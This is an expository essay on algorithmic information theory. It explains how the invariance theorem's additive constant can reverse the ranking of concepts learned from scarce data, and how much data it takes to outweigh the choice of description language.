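# The invariance theorem's additive constant when data about a concept are scarce

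## What does the invariance theorem say, and what is its constant?

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information a single object contains by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million characters that repeat one word have low complexity because a short program can produce them, while a million characters typed at random have high complexity because even the shortest program that produces them is not much shorter than the text itself. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the mid-1960s. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a definition of information, and Chaitin a definition of randomness. Their work grew into the field of algorithmic information theory.

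The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so measuring complexity by program length could seem arbitrary. The invariance theorem partly answers this objection. For any two suitable programming languages, an object's complexity in one differs from its complexity in the other by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the same for every object. That number is negligible compared with the complexity of a long novel, but it can be enormous compared with the complexity of something small. This matters for theories on which a concept such as "horse" or "avocado" is part of a short description of experience, because people often form concepts from very little experience.

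### Programs and shortest descriptions

The theory deals with strings, which are finite sequences of 0s and 1s. A text, a picture or a list of measurements becomes a string once someone encodes it. Programs are also strings of bits, and Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) explain why in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*. The same program takes fewer symbols in a larger alphabet, so a language could look concise merely by having more letters. Counting in bits removes that advantage.

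A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. Every such machine V amounts to a description language. A string p describes x in that language if V, started on p, prints x and halts. The complexity of x on V is the length of the shortest such p:

K_V(x) = min { |p| : V(p) = x }

If no program makes V print x, the complexity is infinite. K(x) without a subscript means the complexity of x on the reference machine, which the theorist has picked in advance.

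Bédard compares two strings of two million bits. The first repeats "01" a million times, and an instruction to print "01" a million times is enough to produce it. The second has no pattern, and its best program is an instruction to print followed by the string itself. Statistics alone would not always distinguish the two kinds of string. The first ten billion decimal digits of π look like independent draws from 0 to 9, and a code based on digit frequencies does not shorten them, but a one-line formula for π generates them all.

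Most strings are patternless, and we can show this by counting. There are 2^n strings of length n, but only 2^(n−2) − 1 programs shorter than n − 2 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So more than three quarters of all strings of length n have no program shorter than n − 2 bits.

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine can also read y. Kolmogorov illustrated it with a table of random digits and a second table containing the last digit of each one's square. The shortest program that prints the second table needs only a few bits to state the rule if the machine can read the first table, but about two and a half bits per digit if it can't.

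K usually stands for prefix complexity, in which no valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where a program stops. The older plain complexity differs from it by at most a logarithmic term, and the theorem holds for both. No algorithm computes K(x) for every x. You can show that K(x) is at most 500 by finding a 500-bit program that outputs x, but there is no general method for showing that no shorter program exists.

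### The theorem and its proof

A universal machine can imitate every other machine once it has a specification of that machine. An ordinary computer that runs an interpreter (a program that reads programs in another language and carries them out) does the same thing. Let U be a universal machine of the kind constructed below. Then for every machine V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

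K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff prove the theorem by a construction, given line by line. Each machine has a finite rule table, so all machines can be listed mechanically as T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on. The machine U counts the zeros before the first 1 in its input, then runs the machine with that number on whatever follows the 1. Any machine V appears on the list at some number e. Let q be the shortest V-program for x, which has length K_V(x). Given e zeros, a 1 and then q, U runs V on q and prints x. This input has e + 1 + K_V(x) bits, and the shortest U-program for x cannot be longer, so the inequality holds with c = e + 1. The same constant works for all strings because the prefix of e zeros and a 1 depends on V and not on x.

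The run of zeros is the simplest form of interpreter, since it only gives V's number in U's catalogue. On a more practical machine, the prefix would be a program in U's language that executes V-programs. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff use LISP as U's language, so they describe the constant as the length of a LISP program that interprets the other language. That length is an upper limit on c. The smallest constant that works may be lower, because U may have short programs of its own for strings that V also describes briefly.

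Some of the arbitrariness in c already appears in the proof. If V is number 1,000 on the list, the prefix of zeros takes 1,001 bits. U could instead read the number in binary, with a 0 before each digit and a 1 to mark the end, which would shorten the prefix to 21 bits. Reordering the list could also give V the number 0. Each of these choices gives a legitimate universal machine.

Exchanging U and V gives an inequality in the other direction, provided V is also universal in the required sense:

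K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c′.

Here c′ is at most the length of an interpreter for U written in V's language. It need not equal c, because a Python interpreter written in LISP and a LISP interpreter written in Python are different programs. If we now let c be the larger of the two numbers, we get the usual textbook form of the theorem, |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c, and this c is the machine constant. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of a 1965 paper, proved the result for conditional complexity from the start, with a constant that depends on neither x nor y. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) still define complexity up to a constant independent of the string, and add that such a constant exists whichever machine is chosen, though its value depends on the machine.

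### Which machines qualify

The proof needs a universal machine that accepts V's program after the prefix without making it much longer. Bédard describes a universal machine W that doesn't do this, although it can compute everything that any computer can. Its input must be the number of the machine to imitate, then a 0, then the program in unary, which is a run of 1s as long as the number that the program's bits encode. A 20-bit program becomes a run of more than a million 1s, and a 21-bit program becomes a run of more than two million. The overhead doubles with every added bit, so no constant can bound it.

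A machine is *additively optimal* if, for every other machine V, its complexities exceed V's by at most a constant. The invariance theorem is about additively optimal machines, and W is not one.

The literature uses the word "universal" loosely. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) asked how far his models depended on the exact choice of Turing machine. He required a universal machine to run any V-program, unchanged, after a fixed prefix that he called "translation instructions". Kolmogorov required only the inequality. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) points out that Solomonoff's condition is stricter, because a machine that accepts only programs of even length can satisfy Kolmogorov's condition but not Solomonoff's. Textbooks differ over which condition they adopt, and some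 never define the term. The difference matters little here, because the same paper proves that both conditions yield exactly the same complexity functions. But a statement of the theorem for any two "universal" machines is correct only if the word has one of these stronger meanings. From here on, "description language" means an additively optimal machine.

### Where the constant vanishes and where it does not

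Suppose c is 1,000 bits and x is a random string of a million bits. Two languages then agree on the complexity of x to within a tenth of a percent. For a string of length n, they disagree by at most c/n per bit, which goes to zero as n grows. In this sense the choice of language does not matter in the limit of long strings, which is the case most of the theory covers.

For the constant to be negligible, though, K(x) must be large compared with c, and a longer x does not always have a larger K(x). A string of a billion zeros has a complexity of about 30 bits plus a few instructions, since a program only has to specify the number of zeros. A disagreement of 1,000 bits is negligible relative to the string's length but much larger than its complexity.

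When K_U(x) is smaller than c, the theorem confines K_V(x) to a range that starts below zero and ends above twice K_U(x). The lower limit rules nothing out, since no program has negative length. It is easy to build a language V that does not stay well inside this range. For any string x, let V print x when its program is the single bit 1. When the program begins with 0, V drops the 0 and runs U on the rest. V is additively optimal, because no string's complexity is more than one bit higher on V than on U, yet the complexity of x on V is 1. V could instead hold a table of a million chosen strings, each with a program of about 21 bits.

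The rules of V now contain the information in x, so an interpreter for V written in U's language would have to contain it too. The constant between U and V is therefore large, which the theorem allows. Once the two languages are fixed, one c covers all strings, but if we fix a string or any finite collection of strings first, we can choose a language that gives those strings short descriptions.

Exact complexity values also depend on the choice of universal machine. Bauwens and colleagues mention that some universal machines give every string an even plain complexity and others give every string an odd one, so asking whether a string's complexity is 14 makes sense only for a named machine. They also observe that "x is simpler than y" would have an objective, if somewhat arbitrary, meaning if everybody agreed on a single language. Without such agreement, the comparison is safe only when the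 difference in complexity between x and y is too large for a change of language to eliminate.

Kolmogorov called it meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 conveys about the sequence 1100, and he wrote that the theorem was designed for quantities of information large enough to make the constant negligible. His example was *War and Peace*, for which he guessed that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He also doubted that anyone could remove the constant by choosing one machine without "explicit arbitrariness". A concept learned from three examples falls between the four-bit sequences and the novel, and the theorem does not determine which it resembles more.

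### Concepts as parts of short descriptions

A record of everything on a market stall could list every property of every item, including its skin, colour, flesh, stone and whether people eat it. It could instead state once what avocados are like (rough green skin, one large stone, oily flesh, edible), then mark which items are avocados and note for each only what the general statement leaves open, such as its size or a bruise. This second method is a two-part code, which consists of a model followed by the data in a form that relies on the model.

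To measure both parts in bits, treat the model as a probability distribution P over possible records. Information theory has a standard way to turn probabilities into code lengths: an outcome with probability P(x) gets a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits. Bédard uses a race between eight horses, in which the favourite wins half the time and each of four outsiders wins one time in 64. A codeword of one bit for the favourite and six for each outsider brings the average report of a winner down to two bits, where a code that ignored the odds would need three. A record that the model makes probable is cheap in the same way, and surprises are expensive. The whole two-part code has length

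K(P) − log₂ P(x),

where K(P) is the cost of the model part. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the connection with Kolmogorov complexity: K(x) is never more than this sum, up to a small correction. The minimum description length principle in statistics tells the researcher to choose the model that makes the sum smallest. A more detailed model costs more to state and usually saves more on the data, so the best model is neither the most detailed nor the simplest one.

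The compression account of abstraction identifies concepts with the model part. On this view, "avocado" is a real kind, or at least a concept worth having, if a shortest description of experience includes it. That happens when stating it once adds less length than it saves over all the items it covers. The account is attractive because it explains why "avocado" is a better concept than "avocado or bicycle" without appealing to anybody's purposes or vocabulary.

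Hu's own proposal is related but more recent and more elaborate. He represents an agent's experience as a string and divides it into parts such that any missing part can be recovered from the others. Concepts compete for new experience, and the one that gives the shorter conditional description absorbs it, so boundaries can move, as the boundary of "planet" did when astronomers excluded Pluto. Hu wants to explain, among other things, why peoples with no common language or schooling all arrive at something like the concept of water.

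A compression account has a natural answer to that question, which is that the same regularities in the world lead to the same shortest description. But this works only if the shortest description contains the same concepts whatever language each learner uses to measure length, which is where the machine constant matters. For a given P, −log₂ P(x) is the same on every machine but K(P) is not, so the choice of language affects only the length of the concept's description. An everyday concept can be stated in a fairly short string, and the theorem is least informative for short strings. Hu's equations have the same problem. They hold up to a logarithmic slack, which he asks the reader to understand asymptotically, over families of strings whose complexity keeps growing, whereas a child's acquaintance with avocados is a single short string.

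### Three kinds of scarcity

A concept is thinly evidenced when the available data carry few bits about it. This can happen in three ways, which need different remedies.

The simplest kind of scarcity is a shortage of instances. Someone may have come across only two avocados in their life. The concept can then shorten the descriptions of only those two, and the total reduction has to be at least as long as the description of the concept itself. More avocados would help, provided they are not all alike.

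Many instances of a concept can still provide little information about it. A thousand photographs of avocados from the same tree in the same light fit both "avocado" and "dark fruit from this tree". If both concepts make each new photograph equally probable, each photograph takes the same number of bits to encode under either, and the thousandth helps no more than the tenth to distinguish them. Like the string of a billion zeros, the data are long but contain little information. A single avocado from elsewhere might help distinguish the two concepts.

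The remaining shortage is of labels. A person may have walked past fruit stalls every day for years but heard the word "avocado" only twice. If their unlabelled experience already contains the grouping, the two labels need only identify it. The relevant quantity is then the conditional complexity of the concept given that experience, which may be very low. In Hu's example, a Chinese speaker who knows horses can learn the word "horse" from one line in a dictionary. Someone who has never seen a horse needs a description of its anatomy and behaviour and a contrast with other animals, which takes far more bits. Even if both hear the word equally often, only the second learner is short of evidence about horses, while the first needs just a few bits to identify which familiar thing the word names. The theorem fixes that small conditional complexity, like any other, only up to a constant.

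## How large is the constant, and can one description language be preferred?

The machine constant has no upper limit. For any number N, there are two additively optimal machines and a string whose complexity differs by more than N bits between them. By the same construction that proves this, the designer of a language can set the exact complexity of every string on a finite list, and can therefore rank any finite list of candidate concepts in any order. This is a further difficulty for the compression account of abstraction.

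### A language built to order

Take m different strings x₁, …, x_m and decide how long the shortest program for each should be. Call these lengths l₁, …, l_m. The programs will come from a prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality, a standard result in coding theory, guarantees that such a code exists if

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … + 2^(−l_m) ≤ 1.

A codeword of length l takes up a share 2^(−l) of the available room. Suppose the shares add up to less than 1, and let L be the greatest of the lengths. Every share is a whole multiple of 2^(−L), so a share of at least 2^(−L) is free, which is enough for one more codeword, r, of L bits. We reserve r for ordinary programs. If the input to the new machine V is the codeword for x_i, V prints x_i. If the input is r followed by a program p, V runs U on p.

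V is additively optimal because every U-program works on V when prefixed with r. The complexity of x_i on V is exactly l_i, since every program outside the table begins with r, and r alone is at least as long as l_i.

Suppose that describing "avocado" on U takes 60 bits, "dark fruit from this tree" 75 and "avocado or bicycle" 90. Suppose also that V prints "avocado or bicycle" for the program 0, "dark fruit from this tree" for 10 and "avocado" for 110, with r = 111. V reverses the order of the three concepts, but every other string takes only three bits more on V than on U, so someone using V for other concepts would hardly notice the difference. The disagreement is much larger in the other direction, because "avocado or bicycle" takes 89 bits more on U than on V. If that string were replaced with one that U can describe only in a million bits, the disagreement would grow to nearly a million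 bits.

A designer can also make the shortest program for a single concept very long. Suppose V runs U on whatever follows an initial 0, but loops forever whenever U would print "avocado". V prints "avocado" only when given one arbitrary 1,000-bit program that begins with 1. For every other string, the shortest program is one bit longer on V than on U. V is still additively optimal, because the larger penalty is finite and affects only one string.

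The theorem limits how much a change of language can alter the length of a string's shortest description, but within that limit the change can differ from string to string. Rankings can therefore change, which they could not if every string gained the same number of bits. In a two-part code, the designer of the language can choose the length of the model part, and so can give any candidate model the shortest total code length on any fixed body of data.

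Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example using algorithmic probability, the chance that a machine prints a given string when its program consists of random coin tosses. Each program p that prints the string contributes 2^(−|p|) to this probability, and the negative logarithm of the total equals the string's complexity up to a constant. Müller takes a string of a million random bits, whose probability on an ordinary machine is about 2^(−1,000,000). On a second machine he gives the string a one-bit program, which raises the probability to at least one half. He thinks the smaller value is obviously the better answer, but notes that the theory offers no evident way to justify preferring it, because in the theory "all the universal computers are created equal".

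### How large are the constants of real languages?

Nobody would use these machines except to make a point, and they show little about languages that people have designed in good faith. Kolmogorov guessed that the differences between such languages would be hundreds of bits. In a 1977 paper that Bauwens and colleagues quote, Leonid Levin observed that Kolmogorov had not explained how to choose a language that would keep the constant so small, and he proposed a specific measure of complexity. He expected it to differ from other natural measures by at most a few hundred bits, and thought that one version might reduce the difference to several tens of bits. Ideally, he wrote, the arbitrariness would amount to a few bits, but that would require a very explicit idea of what "natural" means. As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody has used his measure since.

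Levin wanted the constant to be tens of bits because complexity often appears in an exponent. Bauwens and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects that a coin is unfair because it has produced a very simple sequence. Every particular sequence of n tosses has probability 2^(−n), so improbability alone is not evidence that the coin is unfair. They propose measuring the evidence by multiplying that probability by 2^C, where C is the complexity of the sequence, to account for equally simple sequences that would have looked just as suspicious. For 1,000 tails in a row, a generous estimate of 100 bits for C gives 2^(−900), and a disagreement of 300 bits about C would make no practical difference.

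The choice of description language would determine whether 40 tails in a row counted as evidence. A language in which the sequence has complexity 15 gives 2^(−25), or about one in 33 million, but one in which it has complexity 45 gives a number greater than 1, which is no evidence. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of basing a standard of statistical proof for the courts on any specific complexity function.

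A few exact figures are known for related constants. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin (1994) designed a universal machine whose programs begin with an expression in a small version of LISP, written in seven-bit characters. The expression can read raw binary data from the rest of the program. On this machine, the complexity of a pair of strings is at most the sum of their separate complexities plus 56 bits. The 56 bits are eight characters of LISP that run one program after the other and join the results. A string of n bits has complexity at most 2n + 140, and also at most n + 441 plus the complexity of the number n.

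Chaitin also computed constants for his incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system of axioms can prove about complexity. A system that takes N bits to state cannot prove that any particular object has complexity greater than N + 735. It also cannot determine more than N + 2,933 bits of the halting probability, the chance that a random program eventually stops.

These constants give only a sense of scale, because they belong to inequalities within a single language and are not values of c. Even in a language Chaitin designed for such proofs, routine bookkeeping takes tens or hundreds of bits, about as many as one might expect an everyday concept to need.

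An interpreter comes closer to c, because its length is an upper limit on the constant in one direction. Chaitin reports that an interpreter for the basic version of his LISP takes 600 lines of C. At 20 characters a line and eight bits a character, that is 96,000 bits. Bauwens and colleagues reach a similar figure from the home computers of the 8-bit era, on which an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes. They call this a rough analogy and put the constants between 10,000 and 100,000 bits. If that is right, Kolmogorov's guess was too low by a factor of about a hundred, at least for languages people program in. However, programmers do not usually try to make interpreters as short as possible, and the smallest constant could be far below the length of any interpreter yet written.

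Much smaller figures exist for languages built for the purpose. According to Bauwens and colleagues, John Tromp compressed a universal program to 425 bits in combinatory logic, a notation in which every program is a combination of a few basic functions. He also proved an inequality for pairs, somewhat different from Chaitin's, with a constant of 1,876 bits. Stay's *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* (algorithmic information theory) describes a language called Keraia that has a universal program of only six bits, 111000. But this program means "apply the identity operator to what follows", and Keraia then interprets the rest of the input as usual, so we can't infer from the program's length how many bits Keraia would need to imitate LISP, or LISP to imitate Keraia.

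A lower limit on c is harder to find than an upper one. It requires a string with a short program in one language and a proof that the string has no short program in the other, and such proofs are rare. For pairs of languages that people use, we have upper limits of tens of thousands of bits and informed guesses that c is hundreds of bits. Even a constant of hundreds of bits could reverse the order of two concepts whose description lengths differ by 30 bits.

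### Would the smallest machine do?

A rigged machine has its favourite strings written into its rules, which makes the rules long. An obvious remedy is to accept only machines with short rules. An inequality in Müller shows how much protection this gives. Let K_U(V) be the length of the shortest prefix that makes U behave exactly like V. For every string s,

K_U(s) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(s).

A string's shortest description on V can therefore be shorter than its shortest description on U by at most the length of V's description on U. If we accept only machines that U can imitate with a prefix of at most 100 bits, we exclude every machine that gives a million-bit random string a short description. An accepted machine may still shorten the description of a particular concept by up to 100 bits. The inequality does not limit how much longer a string's shortest description can be on V than on U, which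 depends on K_V(U), the length of the shortest prefix that makes V imitate U.

Size also depends on the language used to measure it. Müller's rigged machine takes about a million bits to describe on an ordinary machine. On the rigged machine itself, that description has length zero, and the ordinary machine's takes one bit. Someone who started from the rigged machine and asked for short rules would therefore have no reason to reject it.

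Nor is there a single smallest language. Stay reviews several extremely small ones, including Chris Barker's Iota, which has two symbols, one for a single basic function and the other for applying one expression to another. Iota can compute anything that a computer can, but it is not additively optimal. An Iota program has to spell out a complete binary tree, in which every branching point has exactly two branches. Adding two bits of length multiplies the number of such programs by slightly less than four, but multiplies the number of bit strings by exactly four. Iota therefore needs a growing overhead to encode arbitrary strings, and no constant can cover it. Stay makes the language additively optimal by adding an operation that reads raw bits from the input. Keraia, adapted similarly, is also additively optimal and tiny, but it encodes programs differently, so minimality gives no reason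 to prefer one over the other.

### Müller's random walk over machines

Each of Müller's two machines has a short description in its own language, but the ordinary machine is much easier to imitate than the rigged one. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with a one-bit prefix, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. Müller proposed defining natural machines as those that other machines can imitate easily, taking all machines into account at once.

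He defined a random walk over universal machines. After a universal machine reads one bit of its input, it behaves on the rest like some other machine, and for at least one of the two possible bits that machine is also universal. The walk can start at any universal machine and moves to one of its universal successors, tossing a coin if there are two. If the walk settled into a stationary distribution, in which it spent a fixed share of its time at each machine wherever it began, that share would be a natural weight for the machine. Averaging a string's algorithmic probability over all machines with these weights would then give a value that did not depend on the choice of machine.

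Müller proved that no such distribution exists. His proof uses a machine M₁ that divides its input into blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. As soon as a block consists entirely of zeros, M₁ passes the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine, so M₁ is universal too. But the i-th block consists of zeros with a probability of only 2^(−i). If M₁ has got past the first block without finding one, it behaves like a slightly different machine M₂, which is waiting for two zeros, then like M₃, and so on. The chance that the walk continues along this sequence forever is at least

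(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has a substantial chance of never returning. Since every universal machine can reach every other, this makes the long-run share of each machine zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because it mostly turns into modified copies of itself.

The walk does have a stationary distribution on some restricted classes of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the class resets to the same universal machine whenever a certain string u appears in its input, so the walk keeps returning there. But someone must choose both u and that machine. Even within such a class, his general bounds do not guarantee the result he wanted. If the ordinary machine and the rigged one both belonged to the class, the bounds would imply only that the rigged machine had at most twice the weight of the ordinary one.

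He also found a more general obstacle. Any universal machine remains universal if we add a final step that renames its outputs according to a computable one-to-one rule. For example, the rule might swap only the strings for "avocado" and "avocado or bicycle", which would also swap their complexities. If one class of machines has a stationary distribution, so does the class we get by renaming all its outputs, and the weights carry over unchanged. The walk gives no reason to prefer either class, so no class can be uniquely natural.

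Müller illustrates renaming with a box of gas. To discuss the complexity of the gas's state, a physicist must first encode it as a string, for example by listing the particles' positions before their velocities or the reverse. Different encodings give different complexities, and switching between them just renames the outputs. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant will meet this ambiguity and that "all those attempts must fail".

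This last claim is an argument, not a theorem. It applies to any method that treats all computable encodings as equally good, which a defender of natural languages would dispute. They would say that an instruction to swap two particular concepts has to specify both, while listing velocities before positions takes only a short instruction and can change complexities only slightly. I partly agree, but how short an instruction is again depends on the language. Müller himself seems to have accepted the situation. In *Law without law* (2017), which builds a theory of physics on algorithmic probability, he fixes an arbitrary universal machine and notes that another choice would change the probabilities by no more than a constant factor.

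### A restriction for simple strings

Physicists have a practical reason to care about the constant, because the fundamental laws of physics are very simple. Soklakov (2012), in *Complexity analysis for algorithmically simple strings*, starts from this point. One of the central equations of the theory states that the complexity of a pair of strings equals the complexity of one of them plus the conditional complexity of the other given the first:

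K(α, γ) = K(γ) + K(α|γ) + error.

A compression account relies on something like this equation when it adds the length of the concept's description to the length of the data's description given the concept. In general, the equation's error grows with the logarithm of the complexity. A more complicated version keeps the error below a fixed bound, but if the strings can be described in only a few bits, even a bounded error can be larger than everything else in the equation.

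Soklakov therefore restricts the reference machines. He requires that a more complex machine also be more powerful, so that shorter programs offset the longer description of the machine. For machines that satisfy this condition, and for a finite set of simple strings, he proves the equation with an error that is the same for every pair. Such an error doesn't affect which of several candidates is best, because adding the same number of bits, say 500, to every candidate's total leaves their order unchanged.

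Soklakov's theorem holds only within one description language, so it does not solve the problem across languages. The theorist first chooses a universal machine U, then builds the restricted machine W from it. The theorem also covers only "simple" strings, meaning those with a shorter description on W than on any other machine in a finite comparison set, by a margin large enough to cover the number of bits needed to specify the machines. Two people who started from different universal machines could each satisfy all of Soklakov's conditions and still rank the same concepts differently.

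### Counting what small machines print

Another approach is to run every machine in a standard class of simple machines and see which strings they print most often. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) did this on a large scale in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, because ordinary compression software is of little use for short strings. A compressed file has to include instructions for decompressing it, and these are much longer than a string of ten bits.

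The coding theorem method estimates a string's complexity from its algorithmic probability, which is the chance that a random program prints it. This chance is relatively high if the string has many programs or at least one short one. A string that accounts for one in 1,024 of all outputs gets an estimated complexity of 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024.

The machines were Turing machines with two symbols and five states, in the form Tibor Radó used for his Busy Beaver problem, which asks how long a machine with a given number of states can run before it halts. There are 22^10 such machines, or about 26.6 trillion, but the researchers had to run only 8 × 22^9 of them, just under 10 trillion. For example, they could skip a machine if they had run its mirror image, because the two print mirror-image outputs, and they could skip machines that halt at the first step.

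They also had to decide how long to run each machine. A four-state machine that halts does so within 107 steps, but one five-state machine runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting. They stopped every machine after 500 steps, and argued on theoretical and experimental grounds that the cutoff would miss little. This gave them estimates for all 4,094 strings of up to 11 bits and for most strings of 12 to 16 bits.

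Soler-Toscano and colleagues report statistical evidence that the estimates depend much less on the size of the sample of machines than one might fear. They compared sets of machines with different numbers of states, all in the same formalism, so the evidence supports the claim that adding states changes the estimates little. It does not show how much the estimates would change with a different kind of machine, which is the question that matters for the machine constant.

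The coding theorem holds only up to a constant, and the quantities in this experiment are small. With about 2^45 machines in the class, no string can score much above 45 bits, and the scores of two 11-bit strings differ by less than that. Chaitin's constant just for pairing two strings was larger, at 56 bits. The theorem also applies to one universal machine that reads random programs, whereas the experiment gave equal weight to every rule table of a certain size.

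The scores correspond to some universal machine, but this doesn't support them, because the reverse ranking does too. If we round each score up and add one bit, the lengths for the 4,094 short strings satisfy Kraft's inequality with room to spare. By the table construction, some additively optimal machine then has exactly these lengths as complexities. If we assign the same lengths in the opposite order, the inequality still holds, so some other additively optimal machine ranks the strings the opposite way. The reason to prefer the ranking that Soler-Toscano and colleagues computed must therefore be that Radó's machines are a sensible class to count.

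There is a case for using Radó's formalism, because he designed it for a different purpose, without regard to which short strings it would favour, and other researchers can repeat the count and get the same numbers. Soler-Toscano and colleagues call it a "chosen standard model" and do not claim that the theory singles it out. They accept that the constant can be arbitrarily large and can greatly affect short strings.

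### Choosing a language by agreement

If no language is naturally best, people could still agree on one, and Bauwens and colleagues consider what such a language might offer. The title of their paper asks whether some complexity functions are "more optimal" than others. The choice of machine can affect more than numerical values. Andrei Muchnik and Semyon Positselsky studied the set of all pairs (x, n) for which the prefix complexity of x is less than n. For some universal machines, one can decide whether any given program halts by working out in advance a finite list of yes-or-no questions about this set and then looking up the answers. For other universal machines, this is impossible. This structural difference has no obvious bearing on which language better describes a concept such as avocado.

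Bauwens and colleagues also show how to design a machine that keeps the constants small. They start with a universal machine and build a new one whose programs each begin with one of the 1,024 ten-bit codewords. One codeword makes the new machine run the rest of the program as the original machine would. Others make it do the same and then apply a function to the result, with a separate codeword for each of perhaps a hundred functions that a mathematician expects to need. Applying any of these functions then adds at most ten bits to a string's complexity, and no string's complexity is more than ten bits higher than on the original machine. They offer this as a way to get usable numbers from proofs in combinatorics, where the constants of an off-the-shelf language would be huge.

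Formally, a language that gives useful operations short descriptions is the same as one that contains a table of favourite strings, although the first sounds much more respectable. For example, one of the hundred functions could ignore its input and print "avocado or bicycle". The difference lies in the designer's reasons for including it, which complexity theory has no way to represent.

It might work better to require everyone to fix the language before seeing the data. If a series of coin tosses comes after the choice of language, the chance that the language can save more than k bits on it is less than 2^(−k), by the same counting argument that shows most strings to be patternless. For a saving of more than 20 bits, the chance is less than one in a million. A machine that prints a particular million-bit random string from a one-bit program was therefore almost certainly built by someone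 who already had the string. The requirement excludes Müller's rigged machine without appealing to naturalness.

The rule helps much less with concepts, because the counting argument applies to strings that are random relative to the language, and statements of "avocado" and "dark fruit from this tree" are not random. Both are made of ideas that any designer already knows, such as fruit, colour and tree. Two designers who had never thought about avocados could still choose different ones to give short codes, and the difference in length between the two concepts' descriptions could vary by 30 bits from one language to the other.

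One could also use a large body of past human experience to choose the description language. Bauwens and colleagues tentatively suggest large language models for this purpose. Such a model assigns a probability to any text, and the negative logarithm of that probability could stand in for complexity. This measure would also reflect what people already know, which Bauwens and colleagues consider desirable when judging whether a coincidence is suspicious. But they add that people would first have to agree on which model to use and what data to train it on.

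## How much data does it take to outweigh the choice of language?

We can choose between two concepts without agreeing on a language if the data favour one of them strongly enough. Every instance that one concept predicts better than the other adds to its lead. Changing the language can also alter the lead, but by at most a fixed number of bits, however much data we have. For two given concepts, we can therefore work out how much data we need for the choice not to depend on the language.

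### The threshold

Take two candidate concepts, A and B, and n instances that both of them cover. The two-part code that uses A has length K(A) plus the length of the data when A helps to encode them, and the same goes for B. If the data take d bits fewer per instance with A than with B, averaged over these n instances, then A gives the shorter total exactly when

n·d > K(A) − K(B).

The right-hand side is B's initial advantage, the number of bits by which B's statement is shorter than A's. If A takes 90 bits, B takes 60 and d is 2, the first 15 instances use up B's 30-bit advantage, and A has the shorter total from the 16th.

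The left-hand side is the same in every language, because it depends only on the probabilities that A and B give to the data. The right-hand side can change. As before, let c be the most by which a shortest program on U can exceed the shortest on V, and c′ the most by which one on V can exceed the shortest on U. Moving from U to V can lengthen A's description by up to c′ and shorten B's by up to c, so

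K_V(A) − K_V(B) ≤ K_U(A) − K_U(B) + c + c′.

Both constants appear because, in the worst case, switching from U to V lengthens A's description and shortens the other. If A's lead on U is greater than c + c′, A must also win on V. With d = 3 and interpreters of 10,000 bits in each direction, the low end of the estimates for practical languages, two people who started with no preference on U would need about 6,700 instances to guarantee that they agree.

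With more than two languages, n·d has to exceed B's initial advantage in every one. This requires specifying the languages, because no amount of data is enough for every language a designer could build.

If A and B predict every instance equally well, as with the photographs of avocados from a single tree, d is zero, so no number of instances will outweigh the choice of language.

Two languages can favour different models of the same data despite the invariance theorem. Kolpakov (2026), in *Pushout Attachments and Conditional Complexity of Executable Models*, studies how to choose among the ways of extending a program with new modules. He scores each extension by its error on the data plus λ times its description length, and proves that a change of language moves the best attainable score by at most λc. He adds that the constant "does not make a choice from finite data canonical", because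 a different extension can achieve the best score even when that score barely changes. For example, if A totals 500 bits and B 510 on U, and A totals 520 and B 505 on V, the lowest total changes by only five bits, but the best choice changes from A to B.

### Four examples or sixty-six

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* uses a game in which we can calculate d exactly. A computer program accepts the numbers from 1 to 100 that fit a concept, such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45", and rejects the rest. The learner sees a few accepted numbers, chosen at random, and judges which others the program would accept.

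Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. They are all powers of two, but they are also all even. There are 50 even numbers in the range, so under "even numbers" each example had a probability of 1/50 and takes log₂ 50, or about 5.64 bits, to encode. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, so under "powers of two" each example takes log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The smaller concept gains

log₂(50/6) ≈ 3.06 bits

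per example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle: n random examples have probability (1/|h|)^n under a concept h with |h| members, so the advantage of a smaller concept that still fits grows exponentially with n.

Four examples give "powers of two" a lead of about 12.2 bits, or odds of about 4,800 to 1. Four examples were also enough for the eight people in the experiment, who rated nearly all the remaining numbers as almost certainly in the concept if they were powers of two and almost certainly outside it if they were not.

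Tenenbaum's model of their judgements gives both concepts the same prior probability. The model includes 5,083 candidate concepts, of which 5,050 are intervals such as "16 to 23". The other 33 are mathematical properties, which share half of the prior probability equally. Each property therefore has a probability of 1/66, equivalent to a description of about six bits. Because the two concepts start equal, a single example is enough to make "powers of two" the more probable one.

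A different language could give "even numbers" a shorter description. If every example is a power of two, four examples would outweigh an advantage of 10 bits, and seven would outweigh 20. If the advantage were 200 bits, which is modest compared with the length of an interpreter, someone using that language would favour "even numbers" until they had seen 66 examples.

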